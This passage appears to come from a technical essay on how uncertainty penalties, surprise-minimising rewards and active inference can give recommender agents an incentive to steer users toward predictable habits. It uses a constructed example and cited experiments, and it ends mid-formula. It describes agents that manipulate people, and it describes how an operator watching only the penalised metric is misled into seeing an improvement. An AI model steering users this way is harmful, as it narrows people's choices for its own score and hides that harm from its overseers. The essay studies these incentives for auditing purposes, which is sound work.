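This example uses invented numbers to show how the incentive arises. Maya uses the recommender for ten steps, and the reward at each step measures how well it serves her. While her habits are varied, each step earns a reward of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5. If her habits become typical of viewers in the logs, each step earns 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.1. The agent can serve her throughout, or it can nudge her at step one. The nudge incurs a penalty of 0.2 and makes her habits typical for the remaining nine steps.

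Serving her throughout returns

10 × (1.0 − 0.5λ) = 10 − 5λ.

Nudging her returns

(1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5λ) + 9 × (0.9 − 0.1λ) = 8.9 − 1.4λ.

The nudge gives up 1.1 units of reward and avoids 3.6 units of uncertainty. It therefore wins once λ exceeds 1.1/3.6, or about 0.31.

| λ | Return from serving | Return from nudging | Agent's choice | Reward before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.9 | Serve | 10.0 |
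| 0.25 | 8.75 | 8.55 | Serve | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.2 | Nudge | 8.9 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | Nudge | 8.9 |

At λ = 1, the agent prefers nudging because it scores 7.5 on the penalised objective, while the alternative scores 5. Nudging lowers Maya's reward by 11%, but an operator who watches only the penalised objective would see a 50% improvement.

Keeping λ below 0.31 would prevent the nudge here, but a designer can't always do that. MOPO's guarantee holds only if the penalty covers the model's error, so a badly wrong model may need a large λ. A λ large enough to protect the agent from its model's errors can also make changing Maya worthwhile.

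### An incentive without the behaviour

In this example, the incentive to change Maya appears at a lower λ than the nudging does. Typical habits score 0.9 − 0.1λ per step and varied habits score 1.0 − 0.5λ, so above λ = 0.25 the agent would score higher if Maya already had typical habits. Between 0.25 and 0.31, it leaves her alone only because nudging her would lower its score by more than her new habits would raise it.

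A longer run would remove that protection. Over T steps, the nudge starts to pay when λ exceeds

0.25 + 0.5/(T − 1).

The threshold is 0.75 for two steps and about 0.255 for a hundred. An agent that passes an audit with a short horizon could therefore fail with a longer one, even with the same penalty and the same person.

Below 0.25, the agent still formally has an instrumental control incentive, because the definition requires only that a change in Maya's habits would change the utility. Here, narrowing her habits would lower the utility, so the agent has a reason to keep them varied. An auditor who finds the path must therefore also check the direction of the effect before concluding that the agent would gain by narrowing her habits.

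An agent may also fail to find policies that its objective rewards. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes the agent is capable enough to do what serves its goals. If an offline agent's logs contain no viewers whose tastes narrowed, its world model may also wrongly predict that nine thrillers in a row would leave Maya's tastes unchanged. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise distinguish between an incentive that a recommender could learn and one that its policy actually exploits, and their simulated recommender did exploit the incentive.

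An agent can also change people without any incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might affect a variable in the same way even though the variable has no influence on utility. They deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition. Months of merely cautious recommendations could narrow Maya's tastes this way, and the diagram would not flag it.

An auditor also can't use the criterion to compare the strength of two incentives, such as whether the penalty or the clicks create the stronger incentive for the recommender to influence Maya. Applying the criterion requires the designer to know which variables affect which. This is fairly easy for the agent's side of the diagram, because the designer built the objective and can read off its inputs. The arrow from recommendations to habits is harder to establish because it is an empirical claim about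 people.

### Learning about people and steering them

Researchers who study prediction separate learning from steering in a similar way. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. When a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

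Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate learning from steering with a short identity. Let φ be the predictive model in use now, let θ be a possible replacement, and let R(φ,θ) be the average error of θ on people as they behave under φ. After the firm switches to θ, its error is

R(θ,θ) = R(φ,θ) + [ R(θ,θ) − R(φ,θ) ].

The term before the bracket is the new model's error on people as they already are, so it measures learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by people's response to the new model, so it measures steering. Suppose a platform's new model would mispredict 20% of today's clicks, but only 12% of clicks once viewers have adapted to it. The learning term is 0.20 and the steering term is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08. In the traffic example, the steering term would be positive because drivers' responses increase the forecast's error.

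The identity is trivially true, since it adds and subtracts the same quantity. It is useful because the two terms require different information. Ordinary training on past data minimises only the learning term. To minimise the total, a firm also needs to know how people will respond, which it can find out by experimenting on them or modelling their responses.

A world model of Maya predicts her responses, so an agent that uses it to plan many steps ahead can optimise both terms, even though all its data were collected earlier.

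Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction applies to objectives other than accuracy, so it also fits the constructed example. Take λ = 1, and suppose the agent nudges Maya but her habits don't change. Its return, after the deduction for the nudge, is 4.8, slightly less than the 5 it would get by serving her throughout. The change in her habits, which is the steering term, adds 2.7, for a total of 7.5. Lower penalties add 3.6, and poorer service subtracts 0.9. With no penalty, the steering term would be −0.9, so the penalty is the only reason for the nudge here.

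An auditor with a simulator could do this calculation for a trained agent. The auditor would run the simulation twice, once with the simulated person responding to the agent and once with that response switched off, and score each run with and without the penalty.

### How far the agent can move people

An incentive to steer matters less if the agent has little power to do it. Hardt and colleagues measure this ability as *performative power*. They take all the actions f available to a firm, such as changes to its ranking algorithm, and find the one that would change people most on average:

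P = max over f of the average, across people, of E[ dist(z, z_f) ].

Here z is a person's data as things stand, z_f is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a measure of the difference between them. (The original definition uses a supremum, which allows for cases where no single action reaches the limit.)

Suppose a platform has 100 viewers and the measure is hours of thrillers watched per week. One change would add three hours for 40 viewers and not affect the rest, an average increase of 1.2 hours. Another would add one hour for everyone, an average increase of 1 hour. If these are the only options, P is 1.2 hours. This calculation doesn't require knowing the firm's objective, and the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P.

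Performative power depends heavily on which outcome is measured. A platform that moved viewers from opera to comedy would have none by this measure, because their hours of thrillers would stay the same. The average can also hide harm to a few people. An action that added 20 hours for one viewer and none for the other 99 would average only 0.2 hours per viewer. For an agent that looks after a single resident in a care home, the relevant population is that one person.

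Performative power limits what a firm can gain by steering. Let θ_SL be the model that does best on past data, and let θ_PO be the model that does best once people have responded. Hardt and colleagues prove that

R(θ_SL,θ_SL) ≤ R(θ_PO,θ_PO) + 4·L·P,

where L is the most that the error can change when a person's data change by one unit.

The factor of 4 comes from using a bound of 2LP twice, once for θ_SL and once for θ_PO. Any action moves people by at most P from where they are now, so their behaviour under two different models can differ by at most 2P. The error of any given model can then differ by at most 2LP between those two populations. The proof also uses the fact that θ_SL is the better of the two models on past data.

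If L is 1 and P is 0.01, steering can reduce the error by at most 0.04. If P is 0.3, the limit is 1.2, which doesn't constrain an error that runs from 0 to 1. The result is therefore most useful when power is small. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the bound is not necessarily tight, so a firm with great power over its users might still gain little by steering them. They compare a firm with no performative power to a price taker in economics, which has to accept the market price.

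Hardt and colleagues also examine the sources of this power in a stylised market where people adjust their data to get a favourable decision. Outside options reduce a firm's power, and personalising decisions increases it. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, competition can reduce the power of each to zero. These results assume that people know the rule and respond to it rationally, as a video maker might when choosing titles to suit a ranking algorithm. They apply less directly to a viewer whose tastes drift without her noticing. Outside options still seem likely to matter in that setting, though, and people differ in how many they have. Maya can cancel her subscription, but the care-home resident can't easily choose a different robot.

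### What steering costs the learner

An agent that changes people also damages its own evidence about them. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a model that learns from a sample of n people, up to m of whom change in response to its predictions in each round, and then retrains on the altered sample. They ask how well it can predict the wider population, including people it has never influenced.

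It gives an upper bound on the model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best available model. The bound grows with m/n, the share of the sample that reacts. A larger sample shrinks the ordinary sampling error, but the bound goes to zero only if the reacting share does too. For example, if one viewer in ten keeps adapting to the recommender, the bound stays above zero even after adding a million more viewers.

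Repeated retraining can make it worse. Part of the bound multiplies the effect of the reacting share by

(k^(T−1) − 1)/(k − 1),

where T is the number of rounds and k combines how strongly the data respond to the model with how strongly the model responds to the data. When k is 1.5, this factor is about 8 at T = 5 and about 75 at T = 10. When k is 0.5, it never exceeds 2.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bound with German employment records. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Treating those changes as reactions to a prediction model, they calculate with 95% confidence that the model's error on the population would exceed its training error by at most 0.3. Error here is measured in logistic loss, where a coin-toss prediction scores about 0.69. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of the 0.3, and the 3%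 of people whose features changed account for the rest. The records don't include any predictions, so the calculation gives no evidence that a model changed these people.

This result is compatible with the idea that steering makes people easier to predict. The recommender can become very accurate about viewers whose tastes it has already narrowed while becoming less reliable about newcomers, or about what its own viewers would choose without it. In Rodemann and colleagues' worst case, an extreme version of this, the sample fulfils the model's predictions and the population does the reverse. They call the result an "empirical echo chamber".

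The evidence for the trade-off is theoretical, and a rising upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself rises. The theorems also assume a strongly convex loss, which the neural networks in most world models don't have. But the basic point needs little mathematics, since a log of Maya's choices after three months of thrillers contains less information about what she would have picked from the whole catalogue.

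The initial model has the tightest guarantee of any in the retraining sequence. Rodemann and colleagues recommend combining it with the later samples, which help estimate how strongly people react. For a recommender, this means keeping the first model and the original logs instead of overwriting them at each update, because later data cannot replace a record of what viewers chose before the new program influenced them.

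## Separating lack of data from natural human variation

Once the model knows exactly how often Maya picks a comedy on Fridays, only her mood on the night remains unpredictable. Whether the uncertainty penalty then falls to zero depends on how the program calculates u. If it does, the extra data has removed the agent's reason to make her predictable. But if the penalty stays high because her choices still vary, no amount of data will remove that reason.

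### What the common penalties measure

The methods below train an ensemble in which each model predicts a bell curve for the next state and reward. The centre of model i's curve, μᵢ, is the model's best estimate. The curve's standard deviation, σᵢ, is the predicted spread of results around that estimate.

In MOPO's theory, u has to cover the model's error, which would be zero for a perfect model of a moody viewer. The practical version uses a different quantity:

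u(s,a) = maxᵢ ‖σᵢ(s,a)‖.

This is the largest scatter that any of the models predicts, so it is nominally a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, but *MOPO* presents it as capturing both kinds. The paper acknowledges that the score "lacks theoretical guarantees" but reports that it was accurate enough to perform well.

*MOReL* leaves out the predicted scatter and compares the best guesses:

disc(s,a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ(s,a) − μⱼ(s,a)‖.

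The experiments used four models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they processed the data. If the models disagree, the data probably didn't determine the answer.

It is also possible to combine scatter and disagreement in the ensemble's total variance:

total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The average of σᵢ² is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the μᵢ is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

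Suppose three models predict how many minutes Maya will watch tonight. For broad Maya, they predict means of 28, 30 and 32, each with a standard deviation of 12. For narrow Maya, they predict means of 29, 30 and 31, each with a standard deviation of 3. With unlimited data, all three would predict a mean of 30 for both.

| Score | Broad Maya now | Narrow Maya now | Broad Maya, unlimited data | Narrow Maya, unlimited data |
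|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted scatter (MOPO) | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total standard deviation | 12.1 | 3.1 | 12 | 3 |

MOPO's practical score penalizes broad Maya four times as much as narrow Maya, however well the model has learned her behavior. *MOPO* recommends a smaller λ where the score overestimates the model's error, as it does here. But the same λ applies to every state, so lowering it for broad Maya also weakens the penalty where the model is wrong.

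Disagreement isn't perfectly neutral either, because a varied person's habits take more data to estimate. Estimating a 50% preference for thrillers to within a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 observations, while a 95% preference takes only 19. With 50 observations of each, a detector like MOReL's could classify narrow Maya as known and broad Maya as unknown. This difference disappears as data accumulate.

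The same pattern appears in the theory of pessimism. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) analyses a penalty that is roughly proportional to √(variance/n), where n is the number of observations. The penalty is larger when outcomes vary more, but it shrinks towards zero as n grows. At n = 100, a variance of 4 gives 0.2 and a variance of 1 gives 0.1. At n = 10,000, the same variances give 0.02 and 0.01.

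An auditor can't rely on a method's description to find out which kind of uncertainty it penalises, and the line of code that computes u is better evidence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties as typically epistemic and estimated by ensemble disagreement, which doesn't match MOPO's own formula. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest predicted standard deviation and also describes it as epistemic uncertainty.

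### Deliberate aversion to both kinds

Some designers penalise natural variation on purpose. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) argue in *One Risk to Rule Them All* that an agent in a safety-critical setting should avoid a bad outcome whether the danger comes from ignorance or from chance. Their algorithm, 1R2R, generates imagined transitions from an ensemble of models, makes the worse outcomes more likely, and trains the policy on the result. One way to do this is to value an action by its conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of the total.

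They illustrate the idea with a one-step task in which the action is a number and the reward equals the next state. An ordinary agent chooses action 1, which lies outside the data and looks best only because the model is wrong there. Among the actions in the data, 0.4 has the highest average reward, but its results vary widely. An agent that averages over the worst 10% of outcomes chooses −0.35, which has a lower average but steadier results. It therefore avoids 1 because of the lack of data and 0.4 because of natural variation.

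For bell-curve models, Rigter and colleagues prove that the value of the next state has variance

K²(σ_A² + σ_E²),

where σ_A is the natural scatter, σ_E is the disagreement between models, and K is how steeply the value changes with the state. Suppose K is 1, σ_A is 4 and σ_E is 3, so the standard deviation is 5. The average of the worst 10% of a bell curve lies about 1.75 standard deviations below its centre, which means a deduction of about 8.8. Unlimited data would reduce this to 7.0. Making the person perfectly regular, without collecting any more data, would reduce it to 5.3.

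But K also makes 1R2R milder than MOPO's practical penalty when variation doesn't affect the return. If Maya's comedy nights and thriller nights are worth the same to the agent, K is zero, so 1R2R doesn't penalize her changing moods. MOPO would still penalize the scatter in the state.

Aversion to variation is easy to defend when the person bears the bad outcomes. A patient may reasonably prefer a drug with steady effects to one that is slightly better on average but occasionally dangerous. The aversion is much harder to defend when the person's own choices are what vary, and a formula that uses only the value of the next state can't distinguish the two cases.

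Aversion to natural variation can also arise from pessimism about the model. Ni and colleagues derive it by imagining an adversary who replaces the true model with a worse one and pays a price α for each unit of difference between them. The resulting value is approximately

average V − (variance of V)/(2α).

If the next state is equally likely to be worth 6 or 10, the average is 8 and the variance is 4. With α = 4, the value is about 7.5, whereas a state that is certainly worth 8 keeps its full value. The variance in this formula comes from the true dynamics, so the deduction remains even with a perfect model unless the designer raises α. Ni and colleagues note that other researchers have interpreted this kind of penalty as aleatoric, as epistemic, and as both.

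*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) goes further and bases its pessimism on natural variation alone, because it treats randomness at each step as the main source of overestimation in the values that the agent learns. The paper isn't about people, but it shows that a designer may have an ordinary engineering reason to penalise variation.

### The constructed example with unlimited data

In the constructed example from the previous section, Maya's varied habits had an uncertainty of 0.5 and typical habits had 0.1. We can split the 0.5 into 0.3 for lack of data and 0.2 for natural variation, and the 0.1 into 0.05 for each. Everything else stays the same, with λ = 1.

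If the penalty covers only lack of data, serving her throughout returns 10 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 7. Nudging her returns

(1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3) + 9 × (0.9 − 0.05) = 8.15.

So the agent still prefers to nudge her. With unlimited data, the penalty disappears, and serving returns 10 while nudging returns 8.9.

| Penalty covers | Serve, today | Nudge, today | Serve, unlimited data | Nudge, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
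| Lack of data only | 7 | 8.15 | 10 | 8.9 |
| Natural variation only | 8 | 8.25 | 8 | 8.25 |
| Both | 5 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.25 |

If the penalty includes natural variation, the agent prefers nudging even when its model is perfect. With unlimited data, only lowering λ below about 0.81 would stop it.

When only lack of data is penalised, the agent doesn't need anything close to unlimited data to prefer serving to nudging. Suppose u is a variance, so that its lack-of-data part halves when the data doubles. With two and a half times as much data on both kinds of viewer, serving returns 8.8 and nudging 8.6.

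A penalty on lack of data therefore creates a temporary incentive only if the data arrive before the agent acts. Once the agent has nudged Maya, she no longer produces data about varied habits.

### Why the two are hard to separate

A designer might respond by keeping only the epistemic part of u. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a penalty based on epistemic uncertainty to train a controller for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from recorded data. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy exploited the model's errors. A well-chosen larger value kept the policy in regions where the model was reliable, and its progress in the model then matched the final evaluation. An epistemic penalty can evidently prevent exploitation, at least for a robot.

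*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared how well different penalties track the model's true error. In one test, the researchers trained models on one dataset and measured their errors on data from other policies. In a harder test, they trained policies without any penalty, picked those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the imagined runs in the real simulator. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that a penalty ranks the cases in the same order as the true errors and 0 means no relationship.

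| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted scatter (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

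The top three scores perform similarly despite their different formulas. On HalfCheetah, all three do noticeably worse when the policy is exploiting the model, which is when the penalty matters most.

These results can't show which penalty to use with people. The simulators are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Without natural variation, any scatter a model predicts can only come from its own errors, so MOPO's score works as an error detector. With Maya, the score would also reflect changes in her mood, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

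Tests outside reinforcement learning suggest that the usual estimates often fail to separate epistemic uncertainty (from lack of data) from aleatoric uncertainty (from natural variation). *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison of many methods, in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones. The epistemic estimates predicted where human annotators would disagree just as well as the aleatoric ones, which are meant for that task.

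Estimating the two kinds of uncertainty with separate methods may not be enough to distinguish them. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used separate methods and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two estimates in one model. Some correlation is legitimate. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which studies optical pulse measurements, notes that noisier cases also tend to be rarer in the training data, but argues that the correlation should be low. People with unusual or changeable habits could easily be both noisier and rarer in a platform's logs.

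A high correlation could at least leave the estimates roughly right. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, describe a worse problem, in which the model's ignorance gets counted as natural variation. The scatter that a model learns is approximately

learned σ² = true σ² + (systematic error)².

They show this on artificial data. On one side of the range, the true curve is complicated and has almost no noise. The ensemble smooths over the curve and estimates a lot of noise, and its models disagree little because they all make the same mistake.

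Suppose Maya always watches documentaries before eight o'clock and comedies afterwards. A model that averages over the evening predicts a 50% chance of each at any hour, so it estimates a variance of 0.25 when the true variance is zero. A designer who discards this aleatoric estimate to protect Maya's moods would also discard the only sign that the model is wrong about her.

Jiménez and colleagues also show that an ordinary ensemble misses part of the uncertainty from limited data, because its models all train on the same dataset. To measure the full amount, they trained ten models on each of 20 fresh datasets. Every method they tested underestimated this uncertainty. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, checking for systematic error on held-out data, and using several methods together.

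Repeated observations of the same person also help a recommender distinguish lack of data from natural variation. If predictions for Maya improve when the model gets more data or better features, some of the apparent variation came from missing information. If they stop improving, the remaining variation may be natural, although a missing feature, such as her brother's visits, could still explain it.

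### Rewarding predictability itself

For some agents, predictability is the goal. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, train an agent with the reward

r = log p(s),

where p is the agent's current estimate of how likely it is to be in state s, based on the states it has already visited in the same episode. A state with probability 0.5 earns −0.69 and a state with probability 0.05 earns −3.0. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning.

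An agent trained with SMiRL learned to play Tetris without receiving the game's score. Pieces keep arriving, and a careless player's board fills up in constantly changing patterns. Clearing rows returns the board to familiar, nearly empty arrangements, so an agent that seeks familiar states has a reason to clear them. In two scenarios from the video game Doom where enemies throw fireballs, the agent learned to avoid damage and shoot the enemies. Berseth and colleagues also found that adding the SMiRL reward to a task reward sped up learning substantially more than adding a reward for novelty.

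The agent can also accept surprise now to avoid more later. In a maze called HauntedHouse, it must pass through doors whose positions change every episode to reach a room that its pursuers can't enter. The nudge in the constructed example similarly brings surprise at first and steadier conditions later.

These skills depend on an unstable environment, where disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a static environment SMiRL may find a trivial way to keep its states predictable. In Tetris the disruption comes from falling pieces, and in Doom it comes from enemies. If Maya were the main source of disruption, the same reward would favour making her behaviour more regular.

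More data wouldn't help, because even with a perfect estimate, the expected value of log p is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. If the state records Maya's Friday choice, the agent's average reward is −0.69 when she picks comedies and thrillers equally often, −0.20 when she picks thrillers 95% of the time, and zero when she always picks the same genre.

### Ambiguity in active inference

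SMiRL draws on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that living things stay within a limited range of states by minimising surprise. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) explains that surprise here means the negative logarithm of an event's probability, not the feeling of surprise. An unusually quiet night on a hospital ward is surprising in this sense.

*Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) describes two ways for an agent to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its observations. It can update its model, or it can act to make the world match its predictions. With Maya, the first is learning and the second is steering.

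Active inference turns the principle into a rule for choosing actions. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write the quantity to minimise, called expected free energy, as risk plus ambiguity:

G = D( predicted states ‖ preferred states ) + average H( observations given the states ).

D measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones, and H is entropy. Ambiguity is high when the same underlying situation could produce many different observations. Da Costa and Zhao's group compare the resulting behaviour to that of someone who loses their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where it is easiest to see. Unlike the searcher, who can't move the keys into the light, a recommender may be able to shift Maya towards habits that it can infer more easily.

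Whether the agent gains by doing so depends on how the designer describes Maya. Suppose the state is her general taste, which is either broad or narrow, and the agent has no preference between the two. Broad Maya picks comedies and thrillers equally often, while narrow Maya picks thrillers 95% of the time. The ambiguity is 0.69 for broad Maya and 0.20 for narrow Maya, so G favours narrow Maya by 0.49.

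Now suppose the state is tonight's mood, her choice follows directly from that mood, and the designer prefers both moods equally. Ambiguity is zero for both broad and narrow Maya. Risk is zero for broad Maya and 0.49 for narrow Maya, whose moods are far from the preferred even split. The agent now favours broad Maya by the same amount, although her behaviour hasn't changed.

If the agent observes the state directly, no ambiguity remains. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) define expected free energy in that setting as only the distance from the preferred distribution. An auditor would then need to check whether that distribution includes as much variety as the person has.

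### The dark-room objection

A familiar objection to surprise minimisation is that an agent following it should find an empty, dark room and stay there. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) sets out the argument that leaving the room exposes an organism to more surprise, so the free energy principle seems to give it no reason to leave. The paper offers one possible reply, that humans evolved to leave dark rooms because doing so helped them survive. That may explain human behaviour, but an artificial agent has no such history unless its designer supplies a substitute.

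Another reply is that surprise depends on which states the agent expects or prefers to occupy. An animal that normally eats every day would be in an increasingly improbable state if it starved in a dark room. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains that one can recast any scheme for optimising an objective as minimising surprise, by treating the best states as the agent's preferences. This answers the objection, but the agent's behaviour then depends mostly on what those preferences include. If they cover its own energy but not Maya's freedom to vary, they keep the agent out of the dark room without protecting her.

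A simulation from September 2026 shows a milder version of the problem. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote placed agents on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. An agent could tell whether a source had food only by visiting it. The active-inference agents had no preferences except to avoid running out of energy, and they mostly stayed around one source, while agents designed to keep many future paths open moved between both. The result is weak evidence about active inference in general, because the grid is tiny and the paper develops the second type of agent. But it does show that preferences can keep an agent from starving without making it range widely.

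Berseth and colleagues' work suggests a different answer, that real environments rarely stay quiet. An agent that does nothing will eventually face bad weather, a falling block or an enemy, so it has to act to keep its surroundings stable. This is a good reason to doubt that the agent would sit idle, but it is less reassuring for people who share those surroundings, because the agent may try to control them too.

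Proponents of active inference can also point to curiosity. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues show that expected free energy also rewards actions that reveal something about the state of the world, and a dark room reveals very little. How long the agent stays curious about Maya again depends on how the state is described. If the state is her general taste, the agent has nothing more to learn once it knows that taste, and her nightly variation counts only as ambiguity. If the state is her current mood, the agent learns something new from each choice she makes, and it would learn nothing if she had only one mood.

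## What happened when agents were rewarded for predictability

The constructed example used invented numbers, but three research groups have trained agents whose rewards favoured predictability and have published the results. None of them was studying manipulation. One group wanted a cautious video recommender. The other two wanted agents that learned faster, and one rewarded them for a steadier partner while the other rewarded them for a steadier pattern of energy use.

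### A cautious recommender and the popular categories

Gao and colleagues applied MOPO's uncertainty penalty to a program that recommends short videos. They tested it on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people watched almost all of 3,327 videos. These records can stand in for live viewers because, whichever video the program picks, the researchers can look up what fraction of it that person watched and use that as the reward.

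Like MOPO's practical score, the penalty used the largest scatter any model predicted, in this case for the reward, so it included viewers' natural variation. To measure narrowing, the researchers counted how often the program recommended videos from the dominant categories, the 12 most popular of 31, which cover 80% of the items in the training data. Raising λ increased both the reward per round and the dominant categories' share of recommendations.

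| Method on KuaiRec | Reward per round | Rounds per session | Total reward | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.770 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 0.362 |
| MOPO | 0.892 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 0.479 |
| DORL | 0.767 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 0.379 |

MOPO earned 16% more reward per round than the same kind of agent without a penalty, so an operator who watched only that number would have approved of the change. Its total reward was slightly lower because the simulated viewers left sooner. That drop is smaller than the standard deviations (1.3 and 1.8), so it is weak evidence that the penalty lowers total reward. The rise in the dominant share is larger relative to its spread. On KuaiRand, a second video dataset, the penalty raised the share only from 0.306 to 0.343 and left total reward at 10.9.

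Popular categories are popular partly because people like them, so a higher share isn't always a fault. *ROLeR* (2024) presents a later method for the same benchmark and includes an agent trained on the viewers' true rewards. On KuaiRec, that agent earned a total reward of 36.7 with a dominant share of 0.559, higher than MOPO's. Some of the increase under MOPO may therefore come from predicting viewers better. *ROLeR* treats the share as something to keep within a suitable range, which seems right, although nobody has established what the range should be.

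### The entropy term

DORL is Gao and colleagues' own method. It keeps the uncertainty penalty, P_U, and adds a term for variety, P_E:

reward = predicted reward − λ₁·P_U + λ₂·P_E,

P_E = H(π_β(·|s)) − log|A|.

Here H is entropy, π_β is the policy that produced the logs, and |A| is the number of videos. If there are four videos, P_E is zero in a state where the old recommender showed all four equally often, and −1.39 in a state where it always showed the same one.

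The researchers estimate the entropy from sequences in the logs. If Maya has just watched a football clip, a cooking clip and a comedy, the program finds every place in the logs where someone watched those three in any order, and counts which videos the old recommender showed next. The more varied those videos are, the higher the entropy estimate.

The term depends on the state but not on which video the agent picks now, so it affects the agent's choice only through the states the choice leads to. The incentive to narrow Maya's taste works the same way. If the old recommender showed broad viewers a mixture and narrow viewers only thrillers, P_E raises the value of the state where Maya's taste is broad and offsets some of the uncertainty penalty.

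Like CQL's penalty, though, P_E reflects the old recommender's choices, not the viewer's tastes. With a large enough λ₂, the agent could gain by broadening the tastes of someone who is happy with thrillers. Choosing λ₂ is also difficult. Gao and colleagues searched for good settings in the test environments and used λ₂ = 5 on KuaiRec and 0.05 on KuaiRand, so a designer can't assume that a weight from one platform will suit another.

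### How much depends on when viewers leave

DORL's large gain in total reward, to 20.5, comes entirely from longer sessions, because its reward per round is about the same as with no penalty. A rule in the simulator sets the session length. A simulated viewer leaves when the recommender repeats a category within a window of four rounds, and every session stops at 30 rounds.

If every session ran to 30 rounds and each method kept its reward per round, MOPO would earn 26.8 and DORL 23.0, reversing their order. Gao and colleagues also varied the window. Other methods that plan with a user model could beat DORL when the window was one round, but DORL beat them all when it was longer than three rounds.

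The researchers' reason for the rule came from the logs of a video platform and a music service. People who saw or heard more repetition in a day were less likely to return the next day, even among people who were about equally active. That supports some penalty for repetition, but being less likely to return the next day is a much milder response than leaving at the first repeated category.

The rule had no effect on two other datasets in *ROLeR*, Coat (shopping ratings) and Yahoo (music ratings), where every method lasted the full 30 rounds. Total reward on Coat was 71.2 without a penalty, 71.2 with MOPO and 71.4 with DORL. On Yahoo the totals were 64.6, 65.5 and 66.4. These differences are no larger than the spread in the results, so neither the penalty nor the entropy term made much difference to reward. The datasets lack the category labels needed to check for narrowing.

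Later methods improved on DORL mainly by predicting rewards better. On KuaiRec, *ROLeR* reached 33.2 with a dominant share of 0.444, and *DARLR* (2025) reached 35.2 with a dominant share of 0.487. Both keep an entropy term but recommend the dominant categories more often than DORL does.

*ROLeR* also changes the uncertainty penalty in a way that matters for an audit. It multiplies the predicted reward by one minus the viewer's average distance from the most similar viewers in the training data. A recommendation keeps 60% of its predicted reward at a distance of 0.4 and 90% at 0.1. If the distance depends only on fixed facts about the viewer, no recommendation can change it. But the paper also allows the distance to depend on viewing history, and an agent that could affect the distance through that history would gain by making an unusual viewer more typical.

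None of these experiments could have detected steering, because the simulated viewers' tastes never change, whatever they are shown. The experiments show only that the range of recommendations narrowed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* presents a mathematical model in which tastes do respond to recommendations. In that model, algorithms that aggressively recommend certain items lead users to prefer a narrowing set of items. Showing that an uncertainty penalty can have the same effect would require a simulator with both the penalty and changeable tastes.

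### Rewarding an agent for a stable partner

In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) trained agents to influence their partners, because a partner who keeps changing strategy is hard to learn from. In the paper's example, a volleyball player steps back from the ball so that a hesitant teammate knows to take it. Once the teammate does so reliably, the player only has to learn to work with one strategy.

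Their method, SILI, divides time into repeated interactions. The partner's strategy z stays the same within an interaction and can change before the next one, depending on what the agent did. The agent never observes z, so it learns to estimate it from the previous interaction. Its reward is

R = (1 − β)·R_task − β·d(zʲ, zʲ⁻¹),

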